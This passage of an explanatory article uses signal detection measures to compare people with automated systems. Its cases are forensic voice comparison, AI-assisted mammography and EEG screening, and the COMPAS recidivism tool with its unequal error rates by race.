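Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant made the call at 1 to 20. By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A ratio of 2 raises them only to 1 to 10, or 9%. A judge who compared voices only as well as the listener who always entered 100, and who trusted that number, could decide the case on an impression that justifies a ratio of only about 2.

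Automatic systems can be badly calibrated too. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) examines a glass-comparison method with a Cllr of about 0.15 and attributes 70% of that value to calibration error. A laboratory can at least detect and correct such errors by testing the system on many pairs recorded under the conditions of the case, but nobody tests a judge this way.

There is also no agreed value at which a Cllr becomes good enough for court. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) found in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* that published values depended heavily on the type of evidence, the analysis and the data. The voice system's Cllr, for example, was 0.21 on the full-length recordings and 0.42 on the 15-second extracts. A person's Cllr can therefore be compared with a machine's only if both judged the same pairs.

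### Groups of listeners in the role of a jury

Criminal trials often have juries, whose members can discuss what they heard. In the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked groups of Australians to agree on a likelihood ratio during a video call. The researchers aimed for 12 people per group, but recruitment was difficult. Of the 23 groups in the analysis, only one had 12 members and some had as few as five.

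The groups judged 12 of the original pairs, half of them with the same speaker. Five groups had a lower Cllr than the system and 18 had a higher one. The best group scored 0.38, the median group 0.68 and the system 0.60.

Judged by error counts alone, the listener groups did about as well as the system. When answers of 1 counted as errors, two groups did better than the system, eight did equally well and 13 did worse. When answers of 1 were ignored, eight did better, five did equally well and ten did worse, and three groups made no errors.

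The two measures disagree partly because the groups were much more cautious than the system. Their typical ratio was about a sixth as far from 1 as the system's, so where the system might give a ratio of 60, a group might give 10. Cllr penalizes caution even when every judgment is correct. A group that judged all 12 pairs correctly but always gave a ratio of 2 would score 0.58, only slightly better than the system, which made errors.

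Bali and colleagues consider Cllr more meaningful, because a hesitant identification should affect a verdict less than a confident one. They also point out that their choice of pairs put the system at a disadvantage, because they picked pairs evenly across the range of its earlier answers and so included too many of its worst ones. Random sets of 12 pairs most often gave the system a Cllr of about 0.41. Nobody knows how the groups would have done on those sets, so the result for juries is much less certain than the result for individuals.

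Discussion did seem to help. The groups' agreed answers had lower Cllr values than the averages of their members' earlier individual answers. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier studies had found that people's estimates become less accurate on average when they see others' answers.

### Is it fair to ask lay people for likelihood ratios?

Few people have ever stated a likelihood ratio. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that many listeners may have typed a number for how certain they felt rather than a likelihood ratio. The listeners also received no feedback, while the system was calibrated on recordings like those in the test. A reviewer of the paper suggested calibrating the listeners' answers in the same way before comparing them with the system's.

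The researchers did not apply this correction because judges receive none in court. That is a good reason when asking whether a judge's own assessment would be more reliable than the system's, but not when asking whether people or machines are better at telling voices apart. Answering the second question requires Cllr-min or the AUC, and the study reports neither for its listeners.

The paper reports the distance between each listener's average log-likelihood-ratios for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, and interprets a larger distance as a better ability to distinguish speakers. But the distance also depends on how extreme a listener's ratios tend to be. Squaring every ratio would double the distance without making the listener any better at telling speakers apart. One listener had a much larger distance than the system but a Cllr of 1.43.

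Other studies have calibrated people's answers, with mixed results. In a 2022 study summarised by Basu and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues pooled and calibrated the answers of many British listeners. The listeners' best Cllr was 0.69, worse than the 0.26 of a modern system. In an earlier study with clean sentences under two seconds long, pooled and calibrated listeners scored 0.425, better than the 0.737 of an older type of system, according to Bali and colleagues. Pooling answers from many independent listeners improves the human score, but a judge listening alone does not have that advantage.

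The count of correct answers ignores the size of the numbers listeners gave. No individual listener got more answers right than the system either, so unfamiliarity with likelihood ratios cannot be the whole explanation. But the count is only a partial check, because the listeners' bias towards answering "different" would have lowered their accuracy even if some of them could tell the voices apart as well as the system could.

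A real judge might also try harder than an online volunteer. The researchers answer that the best of their 169 listeners were probably conscientious and talented, and that judges in general are unlikely to do better than they did. But the experiments left out the context of a trial, where a judge or juror knows who the defendant is and has heard the other evidence. That context could shift the criterion towards "same speaker".

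Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely entirely on a validated system and not compare voices themselves. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the question. Morrison directs a company that sells voice comparisons and expert testimony, and Philip Weber has worked for it as a contractor. The team has published its recordings, so others can repeat the test.

Jurors form an impression of the voices and combine it with everything else they have heard, without stating a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio typed into a box may therefore be a poor guide to how much weight that impression gets. A more direct test would give mock juries the same case with either the recordings or the system's likelihood ratio, and compare how often each group reached the right verdict.

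## Doctors and AI reading the same scans and recordings

Breast screening has produced many of the largest comparisons between doctors and AI. Women without symptoms have regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and radiologists decide whom to recall for further tests. The signal is breast cancer, and a recall is a "yes". In most of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive because radiologists are scarce. Health services therefore want to know whether an AI could do some of the reading.

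### Testing many readers on the same cases

The usual laboratory test is a multi-reader, multi-case study. Several doctors and the AI read the same mammograms, whose outcomes the researchers already know. Each doctor rates how suspicious every mammogram looks, and the researchers use these ratings to calculate an ROC curve and an AUC for that doctor. They then compare the AI's AUC with the doctors' average.

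Because the doctors and the AI read the same cases, an unusually hard set can't put only one side at a disadvantage. The result still depends on which mammograms and which doctors happened to be chosen. A different set of mammograms might have suited the AI less, and a different group of doctors might have been better. An analysis that allows only for the choice of mammograms can show that the AI outperforms these particular doctors, but a hospital needs to know whether it outperforms doctors in general.

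Suppose an AI's AUC is .06 higher than the average of six doctors, and the choice of mammograms gives that difference a standard error of .025. The 95% interval runs from .01 to .11, so the AI appears to be better. But if doctors' AUCs have a standard deviation of .05, testing only six doctors adds a standard error of .05/√6, or .020. The combined standard error is √(.025² + .020²) = .032, which widens the interval to run from just below 0 to .12. Testing 100 doctors would reduce the standard error from the choice of doctors to .005, but only more mammograms could bring the combined standard error below .025.

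A common way to handle both sources is the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which treats each measured AUC as a sum:

AUC = overall mean + effect of the reading method + effect of the reader + interaction of the two + error from the cases

Readers who judge the same cases have correlated errors, and the method estimates those correlations from the data. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021) used it to test whether radiologists' average AUC rose when an AI helped them read three-dimensional mammograms. The radiologists had 2 to 23 years of experience and read 1,000 to 18,000 mammograms a year. Because they varied so much, a different small group could easily have produced a different average.

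### Reader studies since 2019

*Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) combined nine earlier multi-reader datasets, which included 101 radiologists in total. The AI had an AUC of .840 (95% interval .820 to .860), and the radiologists averaged .814 (.787 to .841). The interval for the difference ran from −.003 to .055, so the AI was about as good as the average radiologist but not demonstrably better. Its AUC was higher than that of 61% of the radiologists.

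*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared a Google system with six US radiologists. The AI's AUC was .740 and the radiologists' average was .625, a difference of .115 with a confidence interval from .055 to .175. That interval is twice as wide as the one from the 2019 study, but it still excludes zero. Both the AI and the radiologists scored lower than those in the 2019 study because the cases were different, so an AUC from one set of mammograms is a poor guide to how a reader would do on another.

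*ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of sixteen studies. In the reader studies, AI had a pooled AUC of .87 on ordinary mammograms, compared with .81 for human readers. The advantage disappeared when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had originally made on every woman in a screening programme.

One likely reason is that radiologists work differently in a laboratory, where no patient depends on the answer and cancers are far more common than in the clinic. Another is that the radiologists' original decisions affect which cancers are found. If a radiologist recalls a woman with cancer, a biopsy confirms it. If only the AI would have recalled her, she has no biopsy, and the AI's correct answer counts as a false alarm unless the cancer is found later.

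Studies have also included more doctors. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 mammograms from England's national programme. They scored cancer detection both by breast and by the location of the reader's marks. Scoring by breast counts a hit even when a reader recalls the breast with cancer because of a harmless spot and overlooks the tumour.

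Results in other specialties are similar. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning for the Detection and Segmentation* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies that tested algorithms and clinicians on the same data on thyroid nodules, where the signal is a malignant nodule. The hit rates were almost equal, at .86 for algorithms and .87 for clinicians, but the false alarm rate was .20 for algorithms and .32 for clinicians. These rates give a d' of 1.92 for the algorithms and 1.59 for the clinicians, who were also more willing to call a nodule malignant.

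### A doctor's single point and an AI's whole curve

In everyday screening, radiologists either recall a woman or don't, so each radiologist's decisions give only a single point on the ROC diagram. Comparing the AI's AUC with an "AUC" computed from that point is unfair to the doctor.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) covers 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, with 2,033 cancers. The radiologists who read each mammogram first had a hit rate of .635 and a false alarm rate of .023. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) through that point depends on the curve's shape. It is .81 if straight lines join the point to the corners of the ROC diagram, and .95 if the two distributions are normal with equal spreads. Several AI systems tested on Norwegian screening data have AUCs of about .93, well above the first figure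 but slightly below the second. A single point is not enough to tell whether .81 or .95 is closer to the radiologists' true AUC.

The Danish researchers avoided the problem by evaluating the AI at a single operating point too. They set its threshold once to match the radiologists' hit rate and once to match their false alarm rate, and each time compared the other rate. The table adds d' and c, calculated from the published figures.

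| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | .635 | .023 | 2.34 | 0.83 |
| AI, matched on hit rate | .636 | .025 | 2.31 | 0.81 |
| AI, matched on false alarm rate | .626 | .023 | 2.32 | 0.84 |

The AI and the radiologists performed almost equally well, but they found different cancers. At the matched false alarm rate, the AI flagged 1,156 of the cancers that the programme had detected, and the first radiologists flagged 1,252. Of the interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a normal result, the AI flagged 117 and the first radiologists 39. The first group favours the radiologists because the programme detected a cancer only if a radiologist had seen it, while the second favours the AI because the radiologists as a team had judged those scans normal.

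Newer software may not close that gap by itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares two versions of one AI on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers, and the newer one to 93.5% and 44.5%. The newer version's AUC of .928 was close to those of three other systems on Norwegian data, so AI working alone may be approaching its performance limit on mammograms.

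### When the average doctor looks worse than every doctor

Researchers often plot doctors' average hit rate against their average false alarm rate. As with the pooled answers of the face reviewers, averaging lowers d' when the doctors' criteria differ, because the average of several points on a bending curve lies below the curve.

Suppose three doctors all have a d' of 2 but use different criteria, and an AI has a d' of only 1.8.

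| Reader | False alarm rate | Hit rate | AI's hit rate at the same false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict doctor | .02 | .48 | .40 |
| Moderate doctor | .16 | .84 | .79 |
| Lenient doctor | .50 | .98 | .96 |
| Average of the three | .23 | .77 | .85 |

Each doctor does better than the AI, but the point for their average hit and false-alarm rates lies well below the AI's curve. Those average rates give a d' of 1.48, although every doctor has a d' of at least 2. A paper that plotted only the average could report that the AI outperforms the typical doctor.

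Averaging the doctors' d' values, their AUCs, or their z-transformed rates avoids the error. The z-transform works because it straightens the curve. Here the mean z(H) is 0.98 and the mean z(F) is −1.02, so the difference is again 2.0. The error grows with the spread of the doctors' criteria, so it is most serious in fields where doctors disagree about how much evidence justifies a diagnosis.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

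The largest completed trial of adopting AI in a screening programme, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

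Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (95% interval) | .805 (.764 to .842) | .738 (.689 to .783) |
| False alarm rate | .015 | .015 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
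| d' | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| c | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The false alarm rates were equal, so the extra hits did not come from recalling more healthy women. When only the hit rate rises, c always falls by half as much as d' rises, so the fall in c doesn't show that the radiologists became more lenient.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 82 with AI support and 93 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

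The hit rates also depend on how many cancers were eventually found. The published figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of 420 and 355. Two random halves of the same population should have similar numbers of cancers, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. AI-supported reading probably found cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected for more than two years. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, its true hit rate was about .62 instead of .738.

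Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding them would not have helped the women. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), this is unlikely for most of them, because they were mainly small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found a higher hit rate for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

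MASAI compared two ways of organising a team, so it cannot show whether the AI reads better than a radiologist, or whether the sorting or the marks helped more. Other programmes keep the AI's reading separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI acted as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If its score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hiding the AI's results from the radiologists preserves the independence that made averaging so effective in the face-matching studies.

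England began a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

### Older computer aids

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked mammograms long before modern AI, with disappointing results. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested 19 radiologists on 120 women's earlier mammograms, all originally read as negative. Thirty-one of the women later developed interval cancers.

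| | Recalled cancers | Recalled women without cancer | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CAD | 190 of 589 readings | 287 of 1,691 readings | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| With CAD | 248 of 589 readings | 405 of 1,691 readings | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The hit rate rose from 32% to 42%, but false alarms rose too, and d' hardly changed. CAD had made the radiologists more willing to recall women without making them better at recognising cancer. They could have achieved about the same result by lowering their own criteria. The marks carried little information, since the software marked something on 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases and marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases.

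### Why people miss rare cancers

About a quarter of the women in that test had cancer or would develop it, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 at ordinary screening. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a clinical test, Evans and colleagues slipped known cancers into radiologists' normal work, and the radiologists missed 30% of them.

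When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and look directly at fewer of the targets, which lowers their sensitivity. They also seem to demand more evidence before saying "yes", which raises c. If a change in the criterion alone increased misses from 7% to 30%, the criterion would have moved up by 0.95 standard deviations. Some movement is reasonable, because the best criterion is stricter when signals are rare.

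Doctors become more reluctant to report cancer during a long run of healthy patients, but an AI with a fixed threshold does not. Doctors' hit and false alarm rates in a reader study with many cancers are therefore a poor guide to their rates in the clinic. The AUC is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the criterion, but it will also be misleading if doctors search less thoroughly in the clinic than in the study.

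A second reader helps with rare cancers, but how they help depends on whether the two readers work together. In an earlier study by Kunar and colleagues, pairs who searched the same mammogram together in one room became more sensitive. Pairs who worked separately also found more cancers, but they did so because their combined answers were less conservative.

### Computer prompts in a search for rare cancers

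Kunar tested whether computer prompts could reduce the misses. In each of two experiments, 20 students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. A red box correctly marked 60 of the cancers, was in the wrong place for 20, and was absent for the other 20. A quarter of the cancer-free mammograms also had a box.

The order of the results was the same in both experiments, and the differences were statistically significant.

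| Prompt when a cancer was present | Misses | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fewest | Highest | Lowest |
| In the wrong place | Intermediate | Lowest | Intermediate |
| Absent | Most | Intermediate | Highest |

Sensitivity (d') was lowest when the box was in the wrong place. Students missed fewer cancers with a misplaced box than with no box, but boxes also caused false alarms on cancer-free mammograms. Some of the hits may also have been mistaken, because the students only had to say whether there was a cancer. A student who mistook the tissue inside a misplaced box for a tumour got credit for finding the real one. Scoring by location, as Taib and colleagues did, would catch this.

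The high d' with correct prompts measures the student and the box together. The box added information, so the high d' does not mean that the students' eyesight or judgment improved. A cancer-free mammogram cannot have a correctly placed box, so the analysis has to use the false alarm rate from another condition. Extra hits then both raise d' and lower c, which makes it hard to separate a gain in sensitivity from a shift in bias.

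Students missed 21% of cancers when they gave a first answer before seeing the prompts, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared immediately. False alarm rates did not differ significantly. When the prompt was correct, however, the delay increased misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students were reluctant to abandon their first answer. When students could choose whether to see the prompts, they asked for them on only 34% of trials and missed 32% of cancers, although they also raised fewer false alarms.

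Written advice can shift the criterion even when no box marks a spot on the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed 152 students mammograms alongside messages such as "Cancer Present". Students were far more willing to report a cancer after such a message, while d' showed no significant overall change. The advice was right two-thirds of the time, so a warning raised the probability of a cancer from 10% to 18%, which justified some shift under the two-criterion model described earlier. Students missed the fewest cancers when suspicious mammograms came with a definite warning and the rest came with no message.

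Both studies used students and made cancers at least ten times as common as in screening. Experienced radiologists may be better at dismissing false prompts, but they also have to keep searching through much longer runs of normal images.

### When the experts' majority defines the right answer

A biopsy can usually establish whether a suspicious spot is cancer. Many other diagnoses have no such test, so researchers treat the majority opinion of experts as the truth. The doctors being compared with the AI then help determine the answers used to score them.

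Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, examined how much this matters. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal was a recording that showed status epilepticus, a dangerous state of prolonged or frequently repeated seizures. Five experts reviewed all 604 recordings, and two more reviewed 382 of them. None had any other information about the patients. The AI came from Ceribell, which also made the EEG device and employed some of the researchers.

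A majority of the experts found status epilepticus in just eight recordings. The AI flagged seven of these and 36 of the others, so its hit rate was .875 and its false alarm rate about .061:

d' = 1.15 − (−1.55) = 2.70

c = −(1.15 − 1.55)/2 = 0.20

These measurements are less precise than they look because they depend on only eight positive cases. The 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about .47 to .997, so d' could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.3 even if the false alarm rate is exact. One more miss would have lowered d' to 2.2, and one more hit would have made it infinite, or 3.1 after the log-linear correction.

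The experts differed widely in how much evidence they needed to flag a recording. One flagged a single recording and another flagged 91. The researchers scored each expert against the majority vote twice, first with that expert's own vote included and then without it. The table shows d', calculated with the log-linear correction from the counts behind the published percentages. Reviewers 3 and 7 saw only 382 recordings.

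| Reviewer | Recordings flagged | Hits, own vote included | Hits, own vote excluded | d', included | d', excluded | AI's d' against the same majority, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 91 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
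| 6 | 17 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The AI's corrected d' was 2.5 when scored against the full majority vote, lower than that of five of the seven experts. When each expert's own vote was excluded from the majority, the AI did better than six of them, even though all the answers were the same.

Counting an expert's own vote inflates that expert's score, but excluding it is also unfair. Suppose five experts split three to two in favour of status epilepticus. If the expert being tested voted yes, removing that vote leaves a tie, so the recording no longer counts as positive and the expert's hit becomes a false alarm. If the expert voted no, removing the vote leaves a majority of three to one, and the miss remains. Excluding a vote can therefore remove hits but never misses. All the experts except reviewer 2 lost hits this way. The AI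 had no vote, so the procedure didn't penalise it in the same way.

Alsherbini and colleagues also had three experts define the truth and tested the other two against it, which avoids both problems. The AI had a median hit rate of 71.4% and a median false alarm rate of 6.1%, compared with 50% and 1.6% for the experts. Both pairs of medians give a d' of about 2.1, so the AI found more cases mainly because its threshold was more lenient. Averaging experts with such different criteria probably makes them look worse than they were.

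The number of "true" cases ranged from 4 to 18 depending on which three experts served on the panel. The AI's false alarms are also less clear-cut than they sound, since 34 of the 36 recordings contained some other abnormality. A lenient threshold may suit an emergency department, where a missed case can lead to brain injury, but unnecessary treatment can also do harm.

Larger panels would make the majority more stable, but it could still be wrong. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) had six examiners classify 149 lumps in the salivary glands as benign or malignant, then checked the answers against tissue samples. In four cases all six agreed and were wrong. If the majority answer had been used as the truth, those four cases would have counted as correct for every examiner and as errors for an AI that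 classified them correctly.

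## Predicting reoffending: the COMPAS risk tool against untrained people

Researchers can check predictions of reoffending by seeing whom the police arrest again, so they don't need experts to supply the right answers. US courts use such predictions in decisions about bail and sentencing. One widely used tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that people recruited online predicted rearrests about as well as COMPAS did.

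The signal here is a new arrest within two years. A "yes" is a prediction of a new arrest, so a false alarm is a "yes" for a defendant who had none.

### Short descriptions and immediate feedback

Dressel and Farid randomly selected 1,000 defendants from a public set of 7,214 people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They turned each record into a short description of the defendant's age, sex, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The police later rearrested just under half of the 1,000 defendants.

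On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 400 people each judged 50 defendants, so every defendant received 20 judgements. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. Another 400 people did the same task with the defendant's race added to the description. For COMPAS, a score of 5 or more counted as a "yes".

### One person, a crowd of 20 and COMPAS

COMPAS correctly predicted whether 65.2% of defendants would reoffend. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reports that participants who did not see defendants' race had an average accuracy of about 62%, while the majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant had an accuracy of about 67.0%. With a neutral criterion, these accuracies correspond to a d' of about 0.78 for COMPAS, 0.61 for the average participant and 0.88 for the crowd. The crowd's lead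 over COMPAS was not statistically significant. A judge deciding alone is more like the average participant than the crowd, and the average participant did slightly worse than COMPAS.

The AUC of .71 that Dressel and Farid published for people also measures the crowd's performance. Participants answered only yes or no, so the researchers used the share of the 20 who said "yes" as each defendant's score. Lin, Jung and colleagues point out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that an AUC calculated this way is often higher than the average for individuals. The COMPAS rates below correspond to an AUC of about .70.

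Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, which Bansak takes as a warning against relying on any one person. But each person made only 50 judgements, so each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even if all 400 people had been equally skilled, chance would have spread their scores from about 41% to 82%, so the range is weak evidence that they differed in skill.

Voting helped much less than it would have if the participants had made independent errors. A majority of 20 independent judges who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 86% of the time. The participants evidently misjudged many of the same defendants, which is to be expected when everyone works from the same few facts.

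COMPAS also shared many of the crowd's errors. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), they agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Together with their accuracies, this implies that both predicted correctly for 507 defendants and incorrectly for 185. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong for only 115.

### Black and white defendants

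In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who had no new arrest, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica should have used standard measures such as the AUC, which showed no racial bias. In signal detection terms, the two sides were measuring different things.

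The table gives d', c and beta, calculated from error rates that *Machine bias* (Farič and Bratko, 2025) collected from earlier studies. The crowd is again the majority vote of 20 people. The last two rows describe a simple statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier offences.

| Predictor | Defendants | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
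| Crowd, race hidden | Black | .708 | .371 | 0.88 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
| Crowd, race hidden | White | .597 | .272 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 1.17 |
| Crowd, race shown | Black | .699 | .400 | 0.77 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| Crowd, race shown | White | .579 | .262 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| COMPAS | Black | .691 | .404 | 0.74 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| COMPAS | White | .521 | .254 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Two-fact model | Black | .784 | .456 | 0.90 | −0.34 | 0.74 |
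| Two-fact model | White | .539 | .253 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.24 |

COMPAS separated future arrestees from the rest about equally well among black and white defendants, which supports Northpointe's point. ProPublica's point is supported by the criterion for predicting rearrest, which was much lower for black defendants. As a result, COMPAS wrongly flagged 40% of black defendants who had no new arrest, compared with 25% of white defendants who had none. Among defendants who were rearrested, it missed 31% of those who were black and 48% of those who were white.

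The crowd showed the same pattern. Its c differed by 0.29 between black and white defendants when the descriptions left out race, compared with 0.43 for COMPAS. If the sample had about 425 defendants in each group, the standard error is about 0.12 for each d' and about 0.09 for the difference in c. The small differences in d' could therefore be due to chance, but the differences in c are too large for that.

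People who didn't know a defendant's race could not apply a different rule to each race, and COMPAS doesn't use race either, so the gap must have come from other facts in the record. In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel explains that black people in the United States are more likely to have earlier crimes on their record, which raises their predicted risk.

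### How different base rates move the criterion

A single cut-off can produce two values of c, as with the false matches from face algorithms, because each group has its own midpoint. For defendants, that midpoint depends on how risk scores are distributed in each group.

Suppose a tool's scores are calibrated, so that of all the people given a 60% risk, the police rearrest 60%, whatever their race. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spreads, Bayes' rule gives a defendant's risk as

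ln(odds of rearrest) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + d' × (distance of the evidence above the midpoint)

where p is the base rate in the defendant's group. If the tool says "yes" above some probability t, its criterion for that group is

c = [ln(t/(1 − t)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]/d'

A higher base rate therefore lowers c, even though t is the same for everyone. The accuracy and error rates of the statistical models imply that the police rearrested about 51% of the black defendants and 40% of the white defendants in the full data. With a d' of 0.8 for both groups and a cut-off at 50% risk, the formula gives these results.

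| Defendants | Base rate | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | .51 | −0.05 | .67 | .36 |
| White | .40 | 0.51 | .46 | .18 |

The tool's false alarm rate is twice as high for black defendants, although it is equally sensitive in both groups and treats people with the same risk alike. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) also concluded that a score that is unbiased in this sense produces unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

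A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. To give both groups a c of 0.2, for example, it would have to flag black defendants above a risk of 55% and white defendants above 44%. Both groups would then have a hit rate of .58 and a false alarm rate of .27. But the court would jail a white defendant with a 50% risk and release a black defendant with the same risk.

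Raising the cut-off for everyone doesn't make the false alarm rates equal. At a cut-off of two-thirds, they fall to .11 for black defendants and .04 for white defendants. Far fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the rate for black defendants goes from twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times.

The measures can't determine which of these arrangements is just. People disagree about how many days in jail are justified for someone who wouldn't have reoffended in order to prevent one crime, and about whether fairness means treating people with the same risk alike or keeping error rates equal across groups. A higher AUC would reduce the errors in both groups but wouldn't settle these disagreements.

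*The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data* (2021) describes a later survey in which each respondent judged a set of real Broward County defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended. Half of the respondents were black and half were white. Their predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, but their error rates were considerably closer to equal across races. Equal base rates should narrow the gap in c, although the mix of respondents had also changed.

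### Removing feedback and making rearrest rare

Lin and colleagues suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people. The short descriptions contained little except the facts that best predict rearrest, and participants could learn from their mistakes. Judges, in contrast, read long files and may never find out what happened to the people they release.

The researchers collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, who again judged 50 defendants each. Participants chose a probability on a 30-point scale, and anything above 50% counted as a "yes". Some learned the outcome after every answer and others never did. The researchers repeatedly told all participants the base rate and paid them up to $5 for accurate probabilities, on top of a $1 fee.

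The original result held up on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. People were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a statistical model. To allow for learning, the researchers counted only the last 10 answers from people who had feedback.

The result changed when the task was to predict an arrest for a violent crime. Only 11% of the same defendants were arrested for one. COMPAS and the statistical model were both right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

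Anyone who answered "no" for every defendant would also have been right 89% of the time, so those accuracies are weaker evidence for the algorithms than they look. The people who did badly were saying "yes" far too often. An observer with a d' of 0.7 would be right 60% of the time with a c of −0.1 and 83% of the time with a c of 0.9. Feedback could therefore have produced the whole improvement by making people more reluctant to predict an arrest, without making them better at telling the two kinds of defendant apart. Lin and colleagues found that people with feedback became less likely to predict reoffending. They also warn that improving how well judges rank defendants could be harder than correcting a tendency to overestimate risk.

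Whether it is fairer to test people with or without feedback depends on the question. Testing without feedback is closer to a courtroom, because judges usually get none. But the statistical model had learned from the outcomes of 6,214 other defendants, while people without feedback had seen no outcomes. To compare how well people and programs use the same evidence, it is fairer to give people feedback or to use a measure that does not depend on the criterion. The voice study raised the same problem, because only the automatic system was calibrated on similar recordings.

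### Giving people and algorithms more information

Lin and colleagues also tested people's predictions for two groups of offenders assessed with another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw only a few facts, as in the original study, while others read a paragraph covering ten risk factors, such as employment, drug use and friends with criminal records.

The extra information hardly changed people's performance. The statistical model ranked offenders better with it, but its accuracy barely improved. Few offenders in these groups had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer was almost always "no" with or without the extra information.

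To compare rankings, the researchers listed the offenders from riskiest to safest and counted how many of those who reoffended were in the top half. A random ranking would put 50% of them there on average. The table shows the results for the longer descriptions without feedback, and a d' calculated from each percentage and the base rate.

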